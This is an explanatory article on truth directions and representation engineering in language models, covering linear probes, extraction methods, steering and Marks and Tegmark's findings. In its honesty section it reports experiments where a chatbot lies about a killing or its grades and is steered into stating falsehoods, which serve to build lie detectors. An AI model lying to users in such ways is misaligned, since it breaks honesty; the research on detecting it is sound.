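# Truth directions and representation engineering: comparing a concept across settings inside language models

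## What does it mean for a model to represent a concept as a direction?

Researchers in representation engineering look for concepts such as truth, honesty or happiness in the numbers a neural network computes internally. They mostly study large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They treat the numbers inside a model at a given moment as the coordinates of a point in a space, and assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. The further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept figures in the text the model is processing. A truth direction is one that separates true statements from false ones. Researchers can extract one truth direction from statements about cities and another from statements about arithmetic, and measure the angle between them.

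The space in question contains the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a language model computes as it processes text. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer, an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the prompt "New Orleans is in", an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), attention lets the vector for "Orleans" take account of the "New" before it. A small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses only the final token's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "aardvark" a low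 one.

An activation is the vector that a model holds at one layer and one token. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studied two Meta models with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Each layer reads a running activation, called the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. Information flows only forward through the text, so in "The earth is round" the activation at "The" contains nothing about the words that follow, as *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) points out. If the model computes anything about the truth of the sentence, it has to show up at or near the end.

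### A picture in two dimensions

Herrmann and Levinstein explain truth directions with a toy model whose activations have only two dimensions. We can add numbers to their example. Suppose the model's activations for many false statements about cities cluster around (1, 1), and those for true ones cluster around (4, 5). The arrow from the false centre to the true centre is (3, 4), which is 5 units long. This arrow is a candidate truth direction. An activation's projection onto the arrow measures how far the activation extends in that direction. We calculate it by multiplying the matching coordinates, adding the products and dividing by the arrow's length. The projection is (3 + 4)/5 = 1.4 for the false centre, 6.4 for the true centre and 4.2 for a new activation at (3, 3).

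A linear probe classifies an activation by its projection onto one learned direction. With a cut-off at 3.9, halfway between the two centres, the cities probe labels the activation at (3, 3) true.

Suppose false statements about plants cluster around (5, 5) and true ones around (9, 8). The arrow from the false centre to the true one is (4, 3), again 5 units long. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For this arrow and the earlier one, (3, 4), it is (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5) = 0.96, close to the 1 that identical directions would give. A plant arrow of (−4, 3) would be at a right angle to the earlier arrow and give 0, while (−3, −4) would point the opposite way and give −1.

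A setting is all the conditions under which someone extracts a direction: the dataset, the task, the wording, the conversation and the model's stage of training. Statements about cities and statements about plants are therefore two settings. Transfer is how well a probe trained in one setting classifies examples from another. In the toy case, the cities probe scores false plant statements at about 7 and true ones at about 11.8. Both are far above the cut-off of 3.9, so the probe classifies every plant statement as true and is right half the time. But it almost always scores true statements above false ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this ordering. It is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect and 0 is perfectly inverted. Here AUROC would be close to 1 while accuracy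 was 50%, and a reader who saw only the accuracy would wrongly conclude that the direction had failed to transfer.

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs, to see whether its output changes. Adding (3, 4) to an activation at the false centre for cities moves it to the true centre. If the model then labels the false statement true, the direction has some influence on its answers.

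### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The idea goes back at least to 2013, when researchers found that the difference between the word vectors for "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as if a single direction represented gender. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

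The strong form of the hypothesis is that models represent all the features they use as directions, and the weak form is that they represent some features this way. The strong form is false, because the open models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, and a single direction can't represent a position on a circle. Lee and colleagues criticize the weak form for being hard to refute, since a defender can dismiss any counterexample by saying that the feature isn't one of the "some". They want researchers to state the hypothesis for one feature at a time, in a given model, at a given place inside it, over a given set of data.

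How well a linear probe works can depend on how the feature is defined. In an experiment on the board game Othello, researchers trained a GPT model on records of games and then trained linear probes to tell from its activations whether a square held a black or a white stone. The probes were only 62–75% accurate. When the researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy at one of the middle layers rose to 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but relative to the player to move rather than by colour. "True" is also a description that people bring to the model, and a direction that fits it fairly well may fit a related property better.

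### Reading and control

The name representation engineering comes from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, October 2023). Zou and colleagues contrast their approach with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network through its neurons and circuits (the connections through which parts of the network carry out a task). Finding circuits takes a great deal of manual work, and they doubt that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle. They propose to work from the top down, taking patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic unit. They want to monitor and change properties that matter for safety, such as honesty or a tendency to seek power, without waiting for a complete account of how the network computes them.

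Representation engineering has two parts, reading and control. Reading means finding where and how a network represents a concept, for example to score each word of a chatbot's answer for dishonesty. Control means changing the representation, for example by adding an honesty direction so that the chatbot lies less. Zou and colleagues warn that what works for reading may not work for control. They also distinguish four levels of evidence. Showing that a direction predicts a concept establishes only a correlation. Strengthening or suppressing the activity along that direction and watching the output tests for a causal effect. Removing the activity and measuring what the model can no longer do tests whether it is necessary, and then restoring it tests whether it is sufficient. Most of their own experiments test for correlation or a causal effect.

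The paper also contains an early argument that similar results across settings point to a single concept. Zou and colleagues extracted truthfulness directions from three different small sets of examples and used each direction to pick answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Averaged over three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, the directions picked the right answer 56.8%, 60.6% and 60.7% of the time, compared with 32.3% for the standard method, which picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Zou and colleagues took this as strong evidence of "a consistent internal concept of truthfulness". The gain over the standard method is large, but the similar scores don't firmly establish a single concept, because different directions can earn similar scores, for instance by following different properties that right answers tend to share.

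### Early truth probes and the correlate problem

Several groups had already used a model's activations to predict whether a sentence was true. Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, among them cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a classifier on activations from five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model. Prompting a model with a few labelled examples did only slightly better than chance. Their classifier was a small neural network with several layers, so it did not identify a direction.

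In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a truth direction without using labels for which statements were true. Answering a question with "yes" and then with "no" produces two statements, exactly one of which is true, so they trained the probe to assign the two statements probabilities that add up to one. The resulting probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. In one model, adding a prefix of wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of the model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not reduce the probe's accuracy. The probes also transferred between unrelated tasks, which led Burns and colleagues to suggest that models may have a representation of truth that does not depend on the task.

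In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered models by shifting activations along learned directions at a limited number of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. This raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, but made it somewhat less helpful. In their summary of the work, they reported that probes at certain heads reached about 83% on the benchmark, while the model's generated text was right only 30% of the time.

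Levinstein and Herrmann doubted that such probes had found truth. Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on sentences containing "not", and Levinstein and Herrmann suspected that they had learned something that only correlates with truth in the training data. Similarly, if every cow in an image classifier's training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand, the classifier can learn to recognise the ground instead of the animal. Researchers can fix this by adding pictures of cows on beaches. Separating truth from its correlates is harder because researchers can only train on statements they can label with confidence. This rules out "We are morally responsible for our choices" and leaves uncontroversial statements, among which truth coincides almost perfectly with being commonly believed or easy to check online.

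The logical method of Burns and colleagues has the same problem. For any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P and the probability that it is false or lacks P always add up to one. A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore satisfy the rules of probability just as well as a probe for "true". Newer work has not removed this worry. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge. When a model produces a falsehood from associations it has learned, the activations largely overlap with those for correct facts.

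### What could a shared direction show?

A property that accompanies truth in one dataset may not do so in another, so a direction that separates true from false statements across varied datasets is a better candidate for truth than one that works in a single dataset. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested whether the directions found in different datasets align. This comparison can rule out a correlated property only if some of the datasets separate it from truth. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed".

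If a model represents truth in the same way in every setting, researchers could train a probe on settled facts and apply it to statements whose truth nobody knows. Herrmann and Levinstein call this property uniformity and make it one of their conditions for saying that a model has anything like beliefs. People who report that two settings yield similar directions may be claiming any of three things about the model, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

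The weakest claim is that the same label can be read out in both settings. Successful transfer establishes this, as when the cities probe sorts the plant statements. The claim concerns what an observer can learn from the activations, and the model might not use that information. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster predicts prices very well by reversing everything the uncle says, but the uncle neither believes these forecasts nor trades on them.

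A stronger claim is that the model uses the same direction in both settings, so that its output depends on where the activation lies along it. Lee and colleagues treat this as logically separate from readability, and testing it requires an intervention such as steering. If the claim holds, steering with a direction extracted from cities should change what the model does with plants. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length, and that comparing them requires choosing how to measure angles. It is also hard to say how the output should change when the concept is truth. If someone edits the activation for "People" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". Herrmann and Levinstein note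 that a change in what a model treats as true has no such fixed effect on the output, because the effect depends on everything else the model is doing.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the same mechanism across settings, including both the computation that sets an activation's value along the direction and the computation that turns this value into output. Either computation can differ between settings that share a direction. For example, a model might evaluate "Paris is in France" by retrieving an association between two names and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" by comparing two quantities, then write both results along the same direction. Steering could not reveal this difference, because it changes the value after the model has computed it. Researchers would have to trace how the model computes the value in each setting, which requires studying the lower-level mechanisms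 that representation engineering leaves aside.

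## How is a concept's direction extracted?

To extract a direction, researchers collect texts that differ in the concept, such as true and false statements, and run the model on each one. They record one activation per text, always at the same layer and usually at the last token. Work on truth mainly uses four methods to reduce these activations to a single vector. Principal component analysis and contrast-consistent search can work with few or no labels, while logistic regression and difference of means require researchers to mark which statements are true. Two of these methods can return very different directions from the same activations.

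### Principal components of paired differences

Zou and colleagues call their reading procedure linear artificial tomography, by analogy with brain scans. They first put each text into a template that asks about the concept. For happiness, the template asks the model to consider the happiness in a scenario, presents the scenario, and ends with "The happiness of the scenario is". They then take the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. Without the template, the resulting direction was much less accurate at telling pleasant scenarios from unpleasant ones.

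Next they sort the activations into pairs and subtract one from the other, which removes whatever the two have in common. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough. They normalize the differences and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They call this direction, the first principal component, the reading vector. PCA doesn't determine which end of the direction stands for more happiness, so they use labelled examples to choose the sign.

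The order of subtraction matters when the direction is the first principal component of the differences. Suppose that every pair consists of an honest and a dishonest example whose activations always differ by the same vector v. If researchers always subtract the dishonest activation from the honest one, every difference equals v. Im and Li (2025) point out in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that the first principal component is then undefined, because the differences don't vary. Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing the sign of every second difference, so that half are v, half are −v, and all the variation lies along v. When they pair unlabelled texts at random, the signs are already mixed.

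In practice, the differences contain more than v, and PCA finds the direction along which they vary most. With a handful of examples in thousands of dimensions, a random sample sometimes includes a superficial feature that ends up in the first component. Zou and colleagues report that this made accuracy much lower in a small fraction of their runs.

### The honesty experiment

To extract a direction for honesty, Zou and colleagues took true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset and presented each one as the model's own reply under two instructions. One instruction was to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other was to pretend to be a dishonest person. They cut each reply off after each token in turn and recorded the activation at the last token kept. Each statement thus gave many pairs of activations with the same partial reply but different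 instructions. They then applied PCA to the differences within these pairs to get one reading vector per layer.

The reading vector identified the instruction with over 90% accuracy on examples not used to extract it. The wording and truth of the replies cannot explain this, because they were the same under both instructions. But the result doesn't establish that the vector tracks lying, since a direction for "playing a dishonest character" would do equally well.

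Zou and colleagues therefore tested scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to. They asked Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, an open chatbot, what it would tell a teacher after copying a friend's homework, and its answer was to admit the copying. They also asked what it would tell the police after killing a person, and its answer was to claim self-defence. The activations over the first 40 tokens of the second answer extended visibly further in the dishonest direction.

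Zou and colleagues then built a simple lie detector, which adds up the dishonesty scores from the middle 20 layers at each token. In one test, the model played a student with a D− who had thrown out the gradebook, so the teacher had to ask everyone for their grades. The model said it would report the D−. When the user added that it had to avoid a bad grade, the model said it would claim a B+, and the detector responded more strongly. The detector also responded to the words "say that I did better" in the truthful answer, where the model only mentioned the temptation to lie. Zou and colleagues conclude that the detector picks up activity associated with the act of lying as well as lies themselves. They illustrate the detector with individual conversations and give no error rate.

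Steering gave causal evidence that the reading vector affects honesty. Adding it made the model answer honestly where it had lied, and subtracting it made the model lie, for instance by placing the world's highest mountain in the United States. A larger test on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, used new vectors extracted by asking for truthful and untruthful answers to ordinary instructions. Steering with these raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2-Chat from 31.0% to 34.1% in the 7-billion-parameter version and from 35.9% to 42.4% in the 13-billion one. Computing a new vector for each question, by running the model under both prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other, raised accuracy much further, to 47.9% and 54.0%. A single fixed direction seems to capture only part of what a request for truthfulness changes inside the model.

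### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues find their label-free probes with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses contrast pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because one text is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No".

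They then train a linear probe that converts each activation into a probability of being true. Call the probability p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimizes the sum of two penalties, averaged over all pairs:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second penalty pushes the smaller probability towards zero. A probe that assigns 0.9 and 0.2 gets a total penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that assigns 0.5 to both gets 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The score for a new question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first example.

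The penalties don't determine whether a high score means true or false. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues tried both readings and kept the more accurate one, so their results use a little information from the labels. Logistic regression trained on labels averaged 83.7% accuracy, 12.5 points more than CCS.

The larger problem, which Levinstein and Herrmann raised, is that features other than truth can pass the same test. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions, however arbitrary, can pass it. If p⁺ is 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and p⁻ is the reverse, both penalties are exactly zero. The feature CCS finds must therefore depend on something else, such as how prominent each feature is in the activations.

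Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, using movie reviews to be classified as positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, CCS and PCA both recovered the reviews' sentiment well. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. PCA now separated the prompts by the added word, and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. The CCS probes differed only in their random initialization. In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly assigned opinion from an expert called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

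Subtracting the averages corrects only for the difference between "Yes" and "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes CCS as removing the most salient feature of the contrast pairs and assuming that the next most salient one is knowledge.

### Logistic regression and difference of means

Labels remove much of this freedom, because researchers can look directly for a direction that separates the true statements from the false ones. Logistic regression multiplies each coordinate of an activation x by a weight and adds the products to get a score, wᵀx. The logistic function σ turns this score into the probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible, and the resulting weight vector w is the direction.

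Marks and Tegmark argue that logistic regression's weight vector w can differ from the direction along which the model represents truth, even if no other feature is correlated with truth in the data. Suppose that the model represents truth along one direction and a city's fame along another, and that the two directions are not at right angles. Each city appears in one true and one false statement, so fame is uncorrelated with truth. But an activation's projection onto the truth direction still depends partly on the city's fame, which makes true and false statements harder to separate. Logistic regression can classify them better by tilting w away from the fame direction, so that fame affects the score less, but this makes w a worse estimate of the truth direction.

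Their alternative is to subtract the average false activation μ⁻ from the average true activation μ⁺:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Famous and obscure cities are equally common among the true and the false statements, so fame cancels out when one mean is subtracted from the other, and θ points along truth. Marks and Tegmark call using θ as a probe "mass-mean probing". After the data is centred, the simplest such probe gives σ(θᵀx) as the probability that a statement is true. This probe doesn't correct for fame, so it classifies less accurately than it could.

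The correction needs the covariance matrix Σ. Its diagonal entries give the variance of the activations in each dimension, and its other entries give how far each two dimensions vary together. Marks and Tegmark compute it after subtracting from each activation the average of its own class, so that Σ describes only the variation that has nothing to do with the label. The corrected probe is

σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x)

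and its direction is Σ⁻¹θ. Multiplying by the inverse Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which the activations vary a lot within each class. Statisticians have known the result since 1936 as Fisher's linear discriminant.

Marks and Tegmark also prove that, with unlimited data, logistic regression finds this direction, Σ⁻¹θ (up to its length), if the true and the false activations both follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance Σ. For the proof, they stretch and squeeze the space until both clouds of activations are round. In a round cloud no direction is noisier than another, so the best classifier points straight from one centre to the other. Undoing the transformation turns this direction into Σ⁻¹θ.

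### One truth direction, two probes

For example, suppose that in two datasets, A and B, the false statements centre on (−2, 0) and the true ones on (2, 0). The truth direction is (1, 0) in both. Difference of means gives θ = (4, 0) for each dataset, so the cosine similarity between the two results is 1.

The datasets differ only in how the activations spread around their centres:

- Σ for dataset A is [[5, 4], [4, 5]], so the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together.
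- Σ for dataset B is [[5, −4], [−4, 5]], so one coordinate tends to rise as the other falls.

The inverse of A's matrix is [[5, −4], [−4, 5]] divided by 9. Multiplying it by θ gives a vector along (5, −4), and the same calculation for B gives one along (5, 4). By the theorem, these are the directions that logistic regression finds if the distributions are Gaussian. The cosine between them is

(5×5 − 4×4)/(√41 × √41) = 9/41 ≈ 0.22

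which corresponds to an angle of about 77 degrees. Someone who compared only the two logistic regression probes would probably report that the model represents truth differently in the two datasets, although it represents truth identically.

The tilt helps each probe on its own dataset. Most of the irrelevant variation in A runs along (1, 1). A step of (1, 1) changes the score of A's logistic regression probe by only 5 − 4 = 1, while a step of (1, 0) changes it by 5. Under the Gaussian assumption, the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on A, compared with 0.90 for the plain difference of means. On B, where the irrelevant variation runs the other way, A's probe drops to 0.77 while the difference of means stays at 0.90. The extraction method can therefore cause poor transfer as well as a low cosine. Marks and Tegmark apply the Σ⁻¹ correction only when they test a probe on the dataset it came from,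 and use the plain difference of means otherwise.

Both directions are valid because each is suited to a different prediction. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls them the "pattern" and the "filter", terms borrowed from brain imaging. The pattern is the best linear prediction of the activation from the concept, and for a yes-or-no concept it points along the difference of means. The filter is the best linear prediction of the concept from the activation, and points along Σ⁻¹θ. The two are guaranteed to point the same way only if the activations vary equally in all directions.

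The distinction also matters for removing a concept from a model. In dataset A, deleting the component along (1, 0) moves the true and false centres to the same point, so no linear probe can tell the classes apart. Deleting the component along (5, −4) disables the logistic regression probe but leaves the centres apart, so a new probe can still recover the labels.

### How far the methods disagree in practice

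The gap can be as wide in language models as in the example. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained 150 logistic regression probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, covering 25 reasoning tasks and three layers in each model. The probes predicted whether copying an activation from the model's step-by-step reasoning into a run without such reasoning would lead to the right answer. The researchers calculated each probe's pattern by multiplying its weights by the covariance of the activations. The pattern was almost identical to the difference of means, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen.

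The logistic regression weights were also less stable than the difference of means. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, versus 0.99 for the difference of means. Any two versions shared three-quarters of their training questions, so probes trained on entirely separate samples would probably be even less similar. Logistic regression probes from two settings may therefore reach a cosine of only about 0.8 even if the settings don't differ.

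In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (November 2026) examined the range of directions between the two methods. With several thousand dimensions and fewer examples than dimensions, Σ has no inverse, so they added a constant λ to its diagonal before inverting it. A small λ keeps most of the correction, and as λ grows the result approaches the plain difference of means. They tested these directions for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The best probes used a λ close to the average variance per dimension and had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference of means. Steering worked best with directions closer to the difference of means. The cosine between the probe end of this range and the difference of means was between 0.25 and 0.46.

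Different extraction methods can find nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic regression with difference of means for two concepts in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the average cosine between the two methods' directions was 0.99 in one model and 0.98 in the other. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen. The paper attributes the lower figure to greater overlap between honest and dishonest activations in Qwen, which makes logistic regression rotate its boundary to classify more of them correctly.

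Training choices may explain some of the variation between studies. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to logistic regression. If the classes are equally large and the penalty is very strong, the direction of w approaches the difference of means. If the penalty is weak and a boundary can separate the examples perfectly, w approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. That direction depends on the few examples nearest the boundary. Two studies that both use logistic regression may therefore extract rather different directions, so a comparison of cosines has to take the penalty into account.

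Difference of means can also give different directions for the same setting, depending on how the examples are constructed. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) constructed the examples in two ways and computed a difference-of-means vector from each set. The cosine between the two vectors was 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. Vectors found by optimization, which adjusts a vector until the model behaves as desired, were almost orthogonal to both in all three models but had comparable effects on behaviour.

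### Features that go with the label

Difference of means includes in θ any feature that is more common among the true statements than among the false ones, or vice versa, because that feature shifts the averages apart. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length as typical examples.

Suppose that truth again separates the centres by (4, 0), but that the true statements are also longer, which moves their centre by (0, 3). The difference of means is now (4, 3), and its cosine with the truth direction is 0.8. If the true statements in a second dataset are shorter by the same amount, the difference there is (4, −3), and the cosine between the two differences falls to 7/25 = 0.28. An imbalance shared by both datasets raises the cosine instead. In three dimensions, suppose that the truth direction is (1, 0, 0) in one dataset and (0, 1,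 0) in another, and that the true statements are longer in both, which adds (0, 0, 3) to each difference. The differences are then (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), and their cosine is 0.9, although the two truth directions are at right angles.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation, an age direction computed from prompts in which the young people were mostly women and the old people mostly men. Steering along this direction changed the gender of the people in the images as well as their age.

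In language models the imbalance can be harder to spot. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied a task in which a model decides whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. Researchers might try to extract a direction for good reasoning by comparing activations from right and wrong answers. But on items where "contradiction" was correct, almost all of the models' wrong answers were "entailment", so the difference of means mostly captured a preference for one label over the other. PCA failed in the same way, and steering with its first component cut accuracy on the entailment items to 44.2%.

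Logistic regression also picks up features that correlate with the label, because they help it classify. Researchers have to remove these correlations from the data. Marks and Tegmark, for example, made false statements about cities by choosing wrong countries at random, with each country as likely to appear in a false statement as in a true one. Otherwise, statements ending in "China" might have been true more often than others, and the truth direction would have included a direction for China. Researchers can balance a dataset this way only for the features they think of.

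## What did Marks and Tegmark find?

Marks and Tegmark revised *The Geometry of Truth* more than once. The December 2023 version covers two Meta models with 13 billion parameters, LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-2-13B. The final version, published in 2024, covers LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. These models are now several generations old, but researchers still use the paper's statements, and some repeated parts of the study on newer models in 2025 and 2026.

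Marks and Tegmark found that the axes separating true from false statements "align often, but not always". They judged whether directions agree from plots, the transfer of probes between datasets, and interventions on the model. The final paper contains no table of cosine similarities.

### The statements

Marks and Tegmark wanted statements so simple that hardly anyone would dispute the labels. They wrote most of them from templates:

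| Dataset | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. | True |
| Spanish translations | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". | False |
| Number comparisons | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. | True |
| Negated cities | The city of Beijing is not in China. | False |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word "uno" does not mean "floor". | True |
| Conjunctions | It is the case both that the city of Paris is in France and that the city of Baghdad is in China. | False |

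All the cities have more than 500,000 inhabitants. Marks, who speaks Spanish, went through the translations by hand and deleted words with several acceptable meanings. The number comparisons come in two sets, one with "larger" and one with "smaller". Both use the numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine except multiples of ten, which gives 45 numbers and 45 × 44 = 1,980 statements per set. The range is narrow because LLaMA-13B spaces small numbers much further apart than large ones. If the sets had included numbers down to one, differences in size would have dominated the plots.

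In the conjunctions, each half is independently true with a probability of about 0.71, so both halves are true about half the time. In the matching set of disjunctions ("either … or"), each half is true with a probability of about 0.29. Marks and Tegmark also used three less tidy datasets from other researchers, one of which includes "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" as a true statement.

A language model learns by predicting text, so a direction that seems to follow truth might only follow how probable the text is. Truth and probability are hard to tell apart in the plain cities set, because the right country is usually also the more probable one. The negated sets separate them, because "Beijing" and "China" occur together so often that a sentence containing both can be probable even when "not" makes it false. LLaMA-13B's top prediction for the word after "China is not a country in"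 was "Asia". In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was −0.63 for negated cities and −0.89 for negated translations. A probe that followed probability would therefore tend to rank false statements above true ones in these sets.

As a further control, Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B write passages of up to 100 tokens, and ended each with either the model's most probable next token or its hundredth most probable. They trained probes to tell the two kinds of ending apart, so the probes learned to detect how probable text is, not whether it is true. These probes did not accurately classify the true and false statements.

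### Patching and plots

Before extracting any directions, Marks and Tegmark had to decide which layer and token to use. They used activation patching to identify the activations on which the model's answer depends. They gave LLaMA-13B a list of Spanish translations, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, ending with the unlabelled statement that "uno" means "floor". They also ran the model on the same list with "floor" changed to "one", which makes the last statement true. Then they copied single activations from one run into the other and recorded how the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE changed.

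The answer depended on three groups of activations. The group at the changed word probably just represents that word. The group at the end of the prompt already contains the answer, since the model's output layer turns these activations directly into tokens such as "true" and "TRUE". The third group is between these two, at the token that marks the end of the statement, in layers 7 to 13 of LLaMA-13B and layers 8 to 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. Marks and Tegmark hypothesized that the model computes and stores the statement's truth value there. They took the activations for their plots and probes from the last layer of this group.

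To plot the activations, Marks and Tegmark subtracted each dataset's average activation and applied PCA. On the first two components, the true and false statements in the simple datasets form separate clusters. When they removed the first few components and trained a new logistic regression probe on what was left, the probe could barely distinguish true statements from false ones.

Truth is therefore one of the largest sources of variation in these datasets, partly because little else can vary when every sentence follows one template. Even in these datasets, truth is not always the largest source. The borrowed statements about companies form three clusters, one for each template used to write them. In the "larger than" set, the first component seems to represent how far apart the two numbers are.

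Marks and Tegmark plotted datasets along the principal components of other datasets to see whether their truth axes agree. Many datasets still separated into true and false statements. The cities and negated cities datasets were a stark exception, because their axes were roughly at right angles. Such a plot shows only two of the 5,120 dimensions of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, so axes that look aligned in it may differ in the others.

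### Transfer between datasets

Probes use all the dimensions of a model's activations. In both LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy. The two datasets have different topics and sentence templates, and comparing two numbers is a different task from recalling what a word means, so a superficial feature of the text probably doesn't explain the result. Truth probes also often worked on the negated statements in LLaMA-2-70B, where a probe that detected probable text should have failed.

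In the 13-billion-parameter model, probes transferred better between some datasets than others. Marks has said that they generally transferred better among datasets that test recall of facts, such as cities and translations, than between these and the number comparisons. The disjunctions never fitted well with the other datasets, and Marks did not know why. Training probes on both plain and negated statements improved them on other negated statements but usually made them slightly worse on other plain ones.

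Difference of means transferred about as well as the other methods. The version with the covariance correction did better on the dataset it came from and worse on other datasets.

### Interventions

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the directions influence the model's answers. They again used a list of labelled Spanish translations that ended with an unlabelled one. When the last statement was false, they added a truth direction to the activations in the middle group, at the end of the statement, to make the model answer TRUE, and when it was true, they subtracted the direction. The directions came from other datasets, such as cities, so the experiment also tested whether a direction extracted in one setting has an effect in another.

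They measured the effect with the normalized indirect effect (NIE), the share of the gap between the model's answers on true and false statements that an intervention closes. Let PD be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over many statements. For false statements,

NIE = (PD after the intervention − PD for false statements) / (PD for true statements − PD for false statements)

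Suppose PD is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the intervention raises it to 0.42 for the false ones. The NIE is then (0.42 + 0.6)/(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.85. An NIE of 0 means the intervention had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones.

The final paper reports these values for directions extracted from cities and negated cities together:

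| Method | LLaMA-2-13B, false to true | LLaMA-2-13B, true to false | LLaMA-2-70B, false to true | LLaMA-2-70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

In the smaller model, difference of means had at least about twice the effect of logistic regression. In the larger model, the gap was smaller, and logistic regression was slightly ahead in one of the two tests. The two methods transfer about equally well as probes, so comparing only their accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

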